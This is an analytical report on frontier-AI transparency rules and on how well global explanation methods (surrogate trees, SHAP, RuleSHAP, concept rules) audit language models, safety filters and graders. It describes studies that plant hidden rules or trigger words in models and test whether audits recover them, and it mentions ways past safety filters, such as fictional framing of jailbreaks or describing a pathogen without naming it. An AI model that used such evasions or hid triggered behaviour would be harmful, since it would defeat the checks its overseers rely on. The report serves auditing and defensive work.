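California's and New York's frontier AI laws both require large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the framework describes the developer's risk thresholds, safeguards, third-party evaluations, cybersecurity, handling of critical safety incidents and internal governance. Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model, with details such as the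 model's release date, languages and intended uses. New York's law also requires developers to file disclosures and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

None of these headings requires an account of which inputs drive the model's outputs. New York's list could grow, because the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write further rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. The department also regulates banks, so it has some experience with model documentation.

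### The evidence in system cards

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with what the Code requires. The models include Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now at least a year old.

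The comparison concerns elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do. Its entries include cyber evaluations with flexible limits on how much text a model may generate, and weapons-related evaluations with "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, it has a 41 per cent chance of solving the task by this measure (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Pass@5 makes sense for a claim about danger because a person who wants a working recipe can try five times and keep the best answer.

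A companion table, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), covers testing by outsiders. The evidence in both tables comes from tests run on the model. The tables cover only elicitation and external testing, so they do not show whether a system card also contains a feature ranking or a surrogate tree. If one does, the developer included it without prompting from the Code.

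### From the average to the worst case

The rules may simply have overlooked a useful kind of evidence. The argument that they have not runs as follows:

1. The safety claims for general-purpose models concern dangerous capabilities, rare harmful behaviour and the strength of safeguards.
2. A global explanation reports how outputs depend on named features, on average, over a chosen set of inputs.
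3. An average over ordinary inputs says little about the worst case.
4. A global explanation of a general-purpose model therefore says little about whether the safety claims are true.

Safety claims mostly concern extreme cases. For example, the Code requires evaluators to match the skills of likely attackers and to test safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions. But the Code also lists discriminatory bias among the tendencies that can create systemic risk, and manipulation can do harm through a small effect on very many people. Suppose a developer claims that its model does not put more pressure on older users than on younger ones when it recommends a purchase. A partial dependence curve for the user's stated age, over a specified set of conversations, would be directly relevant to that claim.

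Partial dependence and permutation importance are averages in the strict sense, because their formulas average over inputs. A surrogate tree is not an average, but its fidelity score is. A tree that predicts whether a model will refuse a request could be right for 99.9 per cent of a million requests and wrong for the other 1,000. If 200 of the million are requests for help with a biological weapon, the tree could be wrong about all 200.

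Even a perfect tree of this kind would not support a claim about capability, because it would show only which requests the model refuses. To find out whether the model can explain how to grow a pathogen, evaluators have to question it, preferably using a version with its safeguards removed. The Code calls for access to such a version where appropriate.

The step from the average to the worst case can be made precise. Give every output a harm score between 0 and 1, and let μ be the average score over a set of requests. By Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability, the following holds for any positive level t:

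share of outputs with a score of at least t ≤ μ / t

If μ is 0.0001, at most one output in 10,000 can have the maximum score of 1. A low average therefore limits how common the worst outputs are in that set, but not how bad they are. For a model that answers 100 million similar requests a day, one in 10,000 would still be 10,000 a day. Attackers increase the risk because they do not pick their requests at random. Once they find a prompt that works, they can send it as often as they like, however rare it is among ordinary users.

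Importance scores and partial dependence curves are even less informative, because they average over many inputs and so make rare effects look small, as with the letters that mention a pregnancy. Suppose adding the sentence "I am a vaccine researcher" to each of a million requests made the model answer ten dangerous ones that it would otherwise refuse. The average rate of compliance would rise by only 0.00001.

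A developer can choose attacks as the inputs for a global explanation. The result can be strong evidence against a safety claim, but only weak evidence for one. For example, a developer could rewrite 5,000 known jailbreak attempts as scenes from a novel. If the model then complies with 9 per cent of them instead of 2 per cent, the developer has learned that fictional framing weakens its safeguards, and the red team knows where to look next. An unchanged rate would provide little reassurance, because the 5,000 attempts contain only tricks that somebody has already collected.

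Tests don't prove the absence of a worst case either. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, and a red team that finds nothing in that time may have missed something. Finding nothing is still evidence, because the team searched for the worst case and could adapt after every attempt, whereas computing an average over ordinary requests involves no such search.

### Filters and graders

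The argument is weaker for the smaller models that developers use within their safeguards and evaluations. The Code gives input and output filtering as an example of a safeguard. A filter that reads each request and returns "allow" or "block" is much like the loan-letter model, because it does one job, it has two possible outputs, and its developer can say which requests it is meant to handle. The developer also has to assess whether its safeguards "work as planned", and concluding that they do is partly a claim about their general behaviour.

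Suppose a developer plans for a filter to respond to the purpose of a request as well as to alarming words. The developer takes 50,000 questions about biology and finds that masking the names of pathogens changes 4,000 of the filter's decisions, while masking any statement of purpose changes 150. This is relevant evidence that the filter does not work as planned. An attacker may be able to get past it by describing a pathogen without naming it, and it may be blocking students with ordinary questions about a disease. The opposite result would suggest that the filter works roughly as planned, but the developer would still need adversarial tests to show that it can withstand an attack. Only experiments can show how closely a small tree can imitate such a filter.

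A grading model is an even better candidate. Developers often use a second model to mark the answers in an evaluation, because people cannot read them all. The result in the Model Report is typically an average of the grader's marks, so a systematic tendency in the grader affects the number officials see.

Suppose the grader gives higher marks to longer answers, so that 200 words of padding add five points out of 100 on average. Under the Code, developers should compare scores with human baselines where these exist. If the model's answers are typically 200 words longer than those of the human experts, about five points of any lead it has may come from length alone. A partial dependence curve of the mark against length would reveal this bias and show roughly how much to correct for it. Because the answers in an evaluation are a fixed and finite set, the developer could also give them and the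 grader to the AI Office so that officials could recompute the curve.

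## Turning text into features that can be explained

Plotting a grading model's marks against answer length is easy, because a computer can count the words in an answer and the mark is already a number. The loan-letter model is harder to analyze this way. Surrogate trees, partial dependence and permutation importance all need a table of feature values and an output that can be compared or averaged. A language model takes in prose and returns prose, so somebody has to supply both.

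In effect, the provider builds two mappings. The first, u = φ(x), turns a letter x into a list of feature values. The second, v = ψ(y), turns the model's reply y into a label or a number. The explanation describes how v varies with u, so it cannot cover anything in the letter that φ omits or anything in the reply that ψ omits.

### What counts as a feature of a letter

Suppose an applicant writes, "I went back to work last year after looking after my mum, I take home £2,400 a month, and I have never missed a rent payment."

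The simplest option is to use table fields. If the bank's form already asks for income and missed payments, the provider can write "Monthly income: 2,400. Missed payments: 0" into the prompt and later change either value without rewriting any sentences. Research on language models and credit often works this way. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* applied SHAP to such fields, though only for 250 sampled cases from each data set, because every altered case requires another call to the model. This approach can't detect any effect of the prose, such as the tone of the letter or the mention of the applicant's mother. The analysis may also leave out some fields. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), which tested language models on financial records including loans, computed SHAP values only for numerical features, so its results could not show whether a category such as the purpose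 of a loan mattered.

If the features are individual words, nobody has to decide in advance which ones are interesting. The provider deletes a word, runs the model again and records the change. This can reveal surprises, such as a slang word that lowers the chance of approval. But a word's effect depends on its neighbours. Deleting "never" from "has never missed a rent payment" reverses the meaning. The word "missed" is part of a point in the applicant's favour here but counts against the applicant in another letter, and an average over many letters mixes the two effects.

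Even choosing a unit of text and a way to remove it takes some care. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) applied explanation methods to "typed decision models", language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The models used three incompatible sets of tokens, so Delaunay scored whole words. On one model, scoring tokens instead made little difference. Replacing a word with a mask symbol worked less well than deleting it, probably because most of the models had never seen such a symbol in training.

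Using concepts instead of words as features solves part of the problem, because a single column such as "mentions a career break" can cover "looking after my mum", "took time out for the twins" and many other phrasings. But someone has to label each letter, and labelling mistakes change the explanation. Suppose the model approves 80 per cent of letters without a career break and 50 per cent of those with one. If half of the letters marked "career break" really describe a long holiday, the approval rate in the marked group is 65 per cent, and the effect looks about half as large as it is.

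The provider could also let another model propose the concepts, as Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) did in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* for models that classify text as harmful or harmless. In one example, the classifier wrongly marked a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. A language model suggests concepts for and against the decision, such as distressing imagery and a culinary context. LIME picks out the words that influenced the classifier, and another model discards any concept that those words do not support. The procedure then merges similar concepts from many examples into a set of general rules.

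The concept rules' advantage over word-based rules depended on the classifier. With IBM's Granite Guardian, the concept rules reproduced between 71 and 98 per cent of decisions, depending on the data set, while the word-based rules reproduced between 22 and 71 per cent. With Meta's Llama Guard, the word-based rules agreed with the classifier at least as often as the concept rules did on most of the data sets. An open-ended list also leaves some concepts out, because it contains only those that the proposing model generates and that a few influential words can support. It could easily miss a writing style that runs through a whole letter, since the model may not propose the style and a few words may not be enough to support it.

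### What counts as an output

The loan-letter model's output is easier to handle than its input because it has only two possible labels. However, a label shows only whether a recommendation changed. If a career break lowers the probability of approval from 0.95 to 0.60, the label is still "approve", so the effect does not appear in an explanation of labels. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label and is counted as a complete change in the recommendation.

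A probability captures both shifts in proportion to their size. Delaunay's decision models return one directly, so the provider would not have to estimate it from repeated runs. However, a probability close to 0 or 1 hardly changes even when the evidence changes a lot. In Delaunay's example, a decision rests on two redundant cues, and removing one lowers the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The provider can explain the log-odds instead, but they give great weight to tiny differences between probabilities near zero.

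It also matters how a number is calculated. Ollama, the software that ran Delaunay's models, returns a "confidence" value next to the probabilities. Delaunay found that this value was a rescaling of the probabilities, and that the formula had changed between two minor releases. For a decision with probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the old formula gives a confidence of 0.632 and the new one gives 0.844. A provider who plotted confidence against income could therefore get a different curve after a software update, even if the model and the letters stayed the same.

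The wording of the question can matter even more. When Delaunay asked whether a patient needed "immediate care", five models with at least 3 billion parameters answered yes for 72 to 100 per cent of patients who were urgent but did not need resuscitation. The share fell to zero when the question explicitly excluded those patients. An explanation of the first answers would have described a different decision from the one Delaunay meant to study.

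If the loan-letter model also writes a note for the bank's reviewer, the provider has to score free text. Length is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but measuring it can't show that notes about self-employed applicants express more suspicion. A second model could rate suspicion from 1 to 5, but its own biases would look like biases in the notes, as with the graders in safety evaluations.

### An effect that is missing from the list

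Dialect is a cause that a list of features can leave out. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reported that African American English affects language models' decisions about people even when nobody mentions race. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian, with the same sentences in standard German. Every model tested linked dialect with negative traits and showed this bias in its decisions. German dialects are also tied to places, so someone could easily list region as a feature and omit dialect.

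Suppose the bank receives 10,000 letters, half from the north and half from the south. The loan-letter model approves 80 per cent of letters in standard language and 50 per cent of those in dialect, regardless of where the applicant lives.

| Region | Letters in dialect | Letters in standard language | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3,000, of which 50% approved | 2,000, of which 80% approved | 62% |
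| South | 500, of which 50% approved | 4,500, of which 80% approved | 77% |

The provider's list includes region but not dialect. A surrogate tree trained on the listed features and the recommendations would attribute a gap of 15 percentage points to region, because region is the only listed feature correlated with dialect. The model doesn't use region, and the real effect of dialect is twice as large. The tree would also be wrong about 2,000 northerners who write in standard language and do as well as anyone.

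If the provider instead edited the letters, replacing every northern address with a southern one, and ran the model again, no recommendation would change. The chart would correctly show that region has no effect, but the documentation would no longer mention dialect.

Either result could mislead the bank. It might delete addresses from all letters and find that the approval rates were still 62 and 77 per cent. Or it might take the flat chart as proof that northerners have no grounds for complaint. With a dialect column, the provider would see the same 30-point dialect gap in both regions and no effect of region, but someone has to suspect that dialect matters before adding the column.

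The provider can partly check for missing features by finding pairs of letters with identical values for every listed feature and running each letter many times. If the model approves one letter in all 20 runs and refers the other in all 20, something outside the list must explain the difference. The check doesn't identify the missing factor, and it can't detect one that always goes together with a listed feature.

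### Planting rules and trying to recover them

A method may fail to find the right rule even when the list is complete. One way to test this is to plant a known rule in a model and check whether the method recovers it, as Sovrano (2025) did in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* The experiment covered GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all released in 2024 or earlier.

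Each model first generated topics related to climate, health and gender equality. Removing duplicates left between 4,179 and 10,544 topics per model. The same model then rated each of its topics from 1 to 5 on 11 properties: conceptual density, technical complication, commonality, social controversy, unambiguity, variation between places, variation over time, interdisciplinarity, positivity, negativity and neutrality. This text-to-ordinal mapping replaces a piece of text with positions on ordered scales. For example, "air pollution" got a 5 for commonality.

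The model next wrote an explanation of each topic, and Sovrano reduced each explanation to seven measures. Length and the Gunning Fog index of reading difficulty came from formulas. Two separate language programs scored sentiment and subjectivity. The model under study rated the other three: slanted framing, information overload and oversimplification.

Sovrano planted the rules by adding an instruction to the prompt whenever a topic's ratings met a condition. There were three versions:

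- **One condition:** if commonality is 4 or less, write a single short sentence, and otherwise write several paragraphs.
- **Two conditions:** if commonality is 2 or less and positivity is 3 or more, write several paragraphs. At a positivity of 4 or more, also frame the topic subjectively and negatively.
- **Disconnected values:** follow the two-condition version, and also use convoluted language if interdisciplinarity is 1, 3 or 5, but not if it is 2 or 4.

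Each version affects several measures. Counting each pair of a rule and an affected measure gives 14 targets per model, or 70 in all.

The main competitor was RuleFit, which Jerome Friedman, who also introduced partial dependence, published with Bogdan Popescu in 2008. RuleFit grows many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It then turns the paths through these trees into candidate rules, such as "income below £30,000 and a missed payment". For every case, a table X records a 1 if a rule applies and a 0 if it does not. Finally, RuleFit chooses a weight w for each rule by minimising

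½ ‖v − Xw‖² + α Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first term is the error in predicting the outputs v. The second is a penalty on the weights that pushes most of them to exactly zero, so only some rules remain. In the loan example, a remaining rule with a weight of −0.35 would lower the predicted probability of approval by 35 percentage points.

Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, first uses SHAP to estimate each property's overall importance. It then changes RuleFit in two main places, giving important properties more chances to appear in the trees and penalizing rules built on unimportant ones more heavily. RuleSHAP also ranks rules by the size of their weights alone, whereas RuleFit marks down rules that apply to very few or very many cases. This should help with rules that affect a small group.

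SHAP normally changes an input and runs the model again, but no one can change the commonality rating of "air pollution" to 2 and keep the topic the same. Sovrano instead found the existing topic with the closest ratings and used its recorded result. The scores therefore describe patterns in the collected data, and correlated properties can share credit, as region and dialect can.

### How often the methods succeeded

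The main measure is mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. A method lists its rules in order of importance, and each planted rule scores 1 divided by its position in the list, or zero if it is not among the first k. MRR@k is the average of these scores. If a method lists one planted rule first, another second and misses a third, its MRR@3 is (1 + ½ + 0) / 3 = 0.5. MRR@1 is the share of planted rules that the method ranks first. A listed rule matches a planted one only if it has the right properties, equivalent thresholds and the right measure.

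RuleSHAP reached an average MRR@1 of 0.571 and RuleFit 0.314, an improvement of 82 per cent. Converted into counts, the published rates look like this:

| Type of planted rule | Targets over five models | Decision tree | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 15 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Two conditions | 25 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Disconnected values | 30 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| All | 70 | 0 | 22 | 40 |

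The better method missed 30 of the 70. Results ranged from 5 of 14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 11 of 14 for GPT-4o. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, RuleSHAP did worse than RuleFit on the simplest rule. The last type is easier than its name suggests, because it includes the length rule from the two-condition version. For GPT-4o, RuleSHAP's top rule for length was this simpler one.

Most of the improvement over RuleFit comes from the measures the model judged itself. On the targets for length, readability and subjectivity, RuleSHAP put 22 of 30 first and RuleFit put 17 first, an improvement of about 29 per cent. On the self-judged measures, RuleSHAP put 18 of 40 first and RuleFit put 5 first. Sovrano treats the self-judged scores as supplementary, and they vary in quality. Ratings of slanted framing correlated at 0.80 with the separate measure of subjectivity, but ratings of oversimplification correlated at no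 more than 0.36 with any independent measure.

SHAP produces no rules, so the test was whether it ranked a relevant property first. It did so in 42 per cent of cases for the GPT models and 33 per cent for the Llama models. In the one-condition version only commonality mattered, yet SHAP ranked it first for only two of the five models. For the other three, an auditor using a plain importance chart would have seen the wrong property ranked first.

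Exact matching is a strict standard, and most failures were near misses with one wrong threshold or property. Sovrano also checked whether the top rule picked out roughly the same topics as the planted one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. By this measure, RuleSHAP (0.76) and RuleFit (0.75) were practically equal. The difference between the two measures matters for documentation because a rule with the wrong property may predict well on the collected topics and still mislead an auditor about the cause.

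RuleSHAP also returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model. In a real audit, the auditor would have to read through them without knowing which one, if any, was planted.

Sovrano defined each planted rule using the same ratings that the methods later received. This favoured the methods, because the list of features was certain to contain the cause. A test of this kind can't show what happens when a provider leaves dialect off its list. It also can't show whether the ratings are accurate, because the model under study produced them and the rule depended on the ratings themselves. Using the model's own ratings is reasonable for studying how its beliefs about a topic shape its answers. But if a loan provider let its own model rate letters for "financial responsibility", the model might give dialect speakers low ratings, and the explanation would then attribute the model's bias to responsibility.

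Some planted rules may have been hard for a method to recover because the models barely followed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between commonality and length under the one-condition rule ranged from 0.87 for GPT-4o mini to 0.15 for the smaller Llama model.

Sovrano also applied RuleSHAP to the models without planting anything. Among other patterns, several models wrote more simply about common topics. On the smaller Llama model, the direction of such effects held for 97 per cent of new topics on average. The patterns are therefore repeatable, but they cannot be checked against a known answer. Sovrano recommends treating extracted rules as "audit hypotheses" and checking them with targeted tests. This recommendation deserves some weight because Sovrano also took part in the study that ranked RuleSHAP second for the AI Act's technical file.

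### Newer tests

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) planted rules by training them into a model, so there was no instruction for the model to ignore. The study produced 720 versions of a small Gemma model, each with a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of ten named fields. An evaluator saw the fields and decisions for ten random cases and had to predict the decisions on the rest. One evaluator sampled decision trees that fitted the ten cases and predicted by majority vote, which is close to building a surrogate. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the hidden tree used one field, 87 per cent with two, 66 per cent with three and 58 per cent with four. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

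The evaluators knew all ten fields, so missing features can't explain the decline. The small number of cases explains much of it. A full tree with four levels has 16 endpoints, so ten cases leave at least six without an example. Accuracy rose when Zhong and colleagues supplied more cases. The result is therefore less discouraging for a provider with thousands of letters, except for rare combinations of features, where it may have only ten examples.

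Delaunay's test, from November 2026, used newer models and planted code words. For example, the instructions might require the model to classify any medical note containing the word "saffron" as an emergency, even if the note was about mild sunburn. Delaunay checked whether each model obeyed and explained only the cases in which it did. The explanations were local, each covering a single note, and used words as features. When there was one code word, every method identified it in at least 95 per cent of cases.

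Combinations of code words were harder. When either of two words was enough to trigger the rule, deleting one word at a time identified the right words only 64 per cent of the time, because the other word still triggered it. SHAP, which removes words in many combinations, identified them at least 97 per cent of the time. But its scores could not distinguish "either word" from "both words", since the two words share the credit equally under both rules. An importance ranking could likewise look the same for two loan models with very different policies, one that refers applicants with a career break or a missed payment and one that refers only applicants with both.

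Four runs of the model can separate them. Write v(a, b) for the output with both words present, v(a) and v(b) for the output with only one, and v(∅) for the output with neither. The interaction is

v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅)

If either word is enough, this comes to 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the rule needs both, it comes to 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The sign was correct in at least 98 per cent of Delaunay's cases. However, the test works only once somebody has identified the two words. A list of 50 features contains 1,225 pairs, but it excludes any pair with an unlisted feature.

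## Surrogate trees and rule lists, and how their fidelity is measured

A decision tree can represent a combination of features without anyone testing each pair in advance, because every question after the first applies only to the letters on one branch. If the loan model refers only letters that mention both a career break and a missed payment, a good tree will contain those two questions one below the other. The tree therefore comes closest of the three items in the provider's file to a full account of the lending rules. Its value as evidence depends on how closely it matches the model, so the provider has to measure that match.

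### Building the tree

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect letters that represent the bank's mail, say 20,000, and convert each one into values for the listed features.
2. Run the model on every letter and record its recommendation. Whether the applicant later repaid plays no part.
3. Set half of the letters aside, and fit a small tree to the features and recommendations of the other half.
4. Run the tree on the letters set aside, and count how often its prediction equals the model's recommendation.

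The last step needs fresh letters because a tree with enough questions can memorise the letters it came from.

In the third step, the usual algorithm tries every available question, keeps the one that leaves the least mixed groups, and then repeats this within each group. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of letters that the model approves. If the model approves 9,000 of the 10,000 letters, the impurity is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A question about missed payments that separates out 500 letters, 350 of which the model refers, lowers the average impurity to 0.142.

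Suppose the model also refers all 100 letters that mention a disability benefit. A question about the benefit would isolate those letters perfectly but lower the average impurity only to 0.164, because it affects so few of them. The algorithm therefore puts the question about missed payments first, and if the provider allows only three questions, the tree may not include one about the benefit.

Suppose the finished tree gives the following results on the 10,000 letters set aside, of which the model again approves 9,000.

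| Group of letters | Letters | Tree's prediction | Disagreements with the model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 500 | Refer | 150 | 70% |
| No missed payment, income above £30,000 | 7,600 | Approve | 100 | 98.7% |
| No missed payment, lower income, employed | 1,300 | Approve | 100 | 92.3% |
| No missed payment, lower income, not employed | 600 | Refer | 150 | 75% |

Each row corresponds to one path through the tree. The provider could also file the rows as a rule list, a series of if-then statements such as "if the letter mentions a missed payment, refer it".

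### Fidelity, accuracy and a tree with no questions

Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the tree and the model give the same output, here 9,500 out of 10,000, or 95 per cent. The *REASONX* paper (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), which describes a tool for querying decision trees, also defines fidelity for a single endpoint of a tree. This is the estimated probability that the model gives the same output as the tree for an input that reaches that endpoint, and it is shown in the last column of the table.

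Accuracy compares predictions with actual outcomes, such as whether applicants repaid. If the model is right about 80 per cent of applicants, a tree with 95 per cent fidelity could have an accuracy anywhere from 75 to 85 per cent, because whenever the two disagree, one is right and the other is wrong. For the same reason, two systems that are each 80 per cent accurate could disagree in up to 40 per cent of cases, so similar accuracy is poor evidence of fidelity.

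A fidelity of 95 per cent sounds high, but a "tree" with no questions that predicts "approve" for every letter would already match the model on 9,000 of the 10,000 letters. If f is the tree's fidelity and b is the fidelity of the best constant prediction, the share of the remaining gap that the tree closes is

(f − b) / (1 − b) = (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.5

A surrogate tree's fidelity is the share of inputs on which its output matches the model's. Suppose a model approves 9,000 of 10,000 application letters, and a tree with three questions about the applicant matches it on 95 per cent of them. Predicting approval for every letter would match the model on 90 per cent, so the tree closes half of the gap between that constant prediction and perfect fidelity. If the model approved only 5,000 of the letters, the constant prediction would score 50 per cent, and a fidelity of 95 per cent would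 close nine-tenths of the gap. A provider that reports fidelity without the constant prediction's score omits the number readers need to interpret it.

The overall figure also doesn't show how well the tree predicts the less common outcome. The model refers 1,000 letters, of which the tree correctly predicts 800. The tree also predicts referral for 300 letters that the model approves. Researchers often combine the two kinds of error in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (here 800 out of 1,100) and recall (800 out of 1,000). For referrals, the tree's F1 is 0.76 and the constant prediction's is zero. But if "approve" is the outcome of interest, the constant prediction has an F1 of 0.95, so a constant rule can score well on F1 too.

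Suppose all 100 letters that mention a disability benefit come from applicants with higher incomes and no missed payments. The tree predicts "approve" for all of them and is wrong every time. These letters make up only a fifth of the 500 disagreements, and they belong to the group with the highest agreement in the table, so an auditor who looked for problems where the tree fits worst would miss them. The pattern would be fairly easy to see in the 500 letters if the provider filed them.

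### What a sample can rule out

Even if the tree and the model agree on every letter in a sample, they may disagree on others. If they disagree on a share ε of all letters, the probability of finding no disagreement in n random letters is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5 per cent when ε is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is roughly 3. After 10,000 random letters without a disagreement, the provider can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

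The bound is much looser for small groups. If 100 of the letters mention a disability benefit and the tree matches the model on all of them, the disagreement rate for such letters could still be about 3 per cent. To lower the bound to 1 per cent, the provider needs about 300 letters from that group.

The calculation assumes that the letters are a random sample of the population the claim covers, and that the provider did not use them to choose the tree. It doesn't apply to next year's letters if applicants start to write differently, or to letters designed to exploit the model.

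### The same outputs for different reasons

Suppose applicants who admit to a missed payment almost always apologise for it, and the model refers letters because of the apology. A tree that splits on missed payments will match the model almost perfectly but give the wrong reason. The error matters to an applicant who missed a payment and wants to know how to word her letter, and to a bank that has to justify its lending rules.

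Language models offer a real example of this gap. *Surrogate Fidelity* compared eleven of them in pairs on yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers first measured how closely two models' log-odds for the answer correlated across questions. They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured whether the deletion had a similar effect on both models. The median squared correlation was 0.72 for the log-odds, but only 0.45 for the effects of deleting a sentence and 0.17 for the effects of deleting a single word.

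Part of the sentence-level gap arises because the models mostly agree on which questions should be answered "yes". Among questions whose correct answer is "yes", the medians were 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for deletions, and among the rest they were 0.41 and 0.43. Before this split, agreement on outputs looked better than it was, much as 95 per cent fidelity does when the model approves nine letters out of ten. The study compared language models with one another, not with trees, but there is no obvious reason to expect a tree with a handful of questions to match a language model's reasons more closely than another language model does.

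A surrogate can also match a model closely but omit a serious fault. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of models that predict stroke outcomes. In eight copies, the flaw lowered the predicted risk for a subgroup of 6 to 13 per cent of patients. A human analyst's surrogate formula had an R² of at least 0.904 on every model, flawed or not, but it allowed for only two combinations of features, both fixed in advance, so it had no term for most subgroups that the flaw might affect. A script that queried the models to search for specific kinds of flaw found all 24, although its authors knew which kinds they had planted.

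### Concept rules for two safety filters

Gajcin and colleagues extracted concept rules from the safety filters Granite Guardian and Llama Guard. These rules are among the few global surrogates that researchers have tested in detail on language models. The method has a local stage, CLoVE, and a global stage, GloVE.

CLoVE explains a single verdict by giving the concepts for and against it. If a filter flags the question "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?", the explanation might be that the prompt is harmful because it requests a weapon, despite the video-game context.

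GloVE then condenses the concepts from many such explanations into a shorter list. It links each concept to the opposing concepts in the same explanation and groups similar ones together. A language model proposes several labels for each group, and a program called FactReasoner estimates how likely each concept is to imply each label. GloVE chooses the label that covers the most concepts, merges those concepts under it, keeps their links to opposing concepts, and repeats the process. The result is a set of rules such as "harmful if the prompt requests a weapon, despite a fictional context". Gajcin and colleagues define this rule to apply only if the prompt contains both the request and at least one of the opposing concepts, so it doesn't cover plain requests for weapons, which the filter presumably also flags.

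For comparison, Gajcin and colleagues used GELPE, an older method that finds influential words and fits a decision tree to them. The table shows the fidelity of both methods on seven collections of test texts. The shares of harmful texts come from *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), except the share for XSTest, which comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). These shares are only a guide, because Gajcin and colleagues may have used different subsets.

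| Test texts | Labelled harmful | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | not reported | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 57% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 50% | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
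| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 44% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

For Llama Guard, GloVE is ahead by this measure only on SafeRLHF. But its F1 scores are much higher than GELPE's on BeaverTails, OpenAI Moderation and XSTest, where GELPE's trees rarely labelled a text harmful when the filter did.

The most impressive figures come from collections that contain only harmful texts. One of these, *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), consists of 100 prompts in five areas of harm. A good filter flags nearly all of them, so a rule that always predicts "harmful" will agree with it on nearly all of them. *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B*, IBM's model card for the filter in the study, gives an F1 of 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests. The constant rule would therefore have a fidelity of about 1.00, higher than GloVE's 0.95 and GELPE's 0.22. GloVE beats GELPE by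 a wide margin because GELPE did so badly.

Llama Guard's results are similar. In *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026), the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.4 per cent of the standard HarmBench prompts and all 50 of the SimpleSafetyTests prompts it was given. A rule that flags every prompt would therefore have a fidelity of about 0.97 on HarmBench and 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests. GloVE scored 0.97 on both.

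The HarmBench result for Granite Guardian is harder to interpret. IBM reports an F1 of 0.80 for the filter on that benchmark. If every prompt is harmful, the filter's precision is 1, so an F1 of 0.80 means it flagged about two-thirds of the prompts. A constant rule would then score only 0.67, and GloVE's 0.98 would be a large improvement. But Gajcin and colleagues don't state which HarmBench prompts they used or how often the filter flagged them, so the constant rule's score in their test is unknown.

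The mixed collections are more informative. If Granite Guardian's verdicts on SafeRLHF are about as balanced as the labels, a constant rule would score around 0.50, and GloVE's 0.84 is roughly two-thirds of the way from there to perfect fidelity. On OpenAI Moderation, where 69 per cent of the texts are harmless, the same assumption puts the constant rule at about 0.69, and GloVE's 0.83 is a little under halfway from there to perfect fidelity. For Llama Guard on the same collection, GloVE's 0.57 is probably worse than predicting "harmless" every time.

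An experiment by Gajcin and colleagues supports this suspicion. They removed the FactReasoner step and measured fidelity again. On OpenAI Moderation, the simplified rules matched Llama Guard's labels on 73 per cent of texts, compared with 56 per cent for the full method in the same experiment. But the simplified rules had an F1 of zero, which means that every match was on a text Llama Guard labelled harmless. A rule that always predicts "harmless" would therefore have matched at least as often.

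A surrogate's accuracy against human labels cannot replace its fidelity to the model. On BeaverTails, GloVE's rules for Llama Guard were two percentage points more accurate than the filter itself, yet the rules and the filter classified 27 per cent of texts differently.

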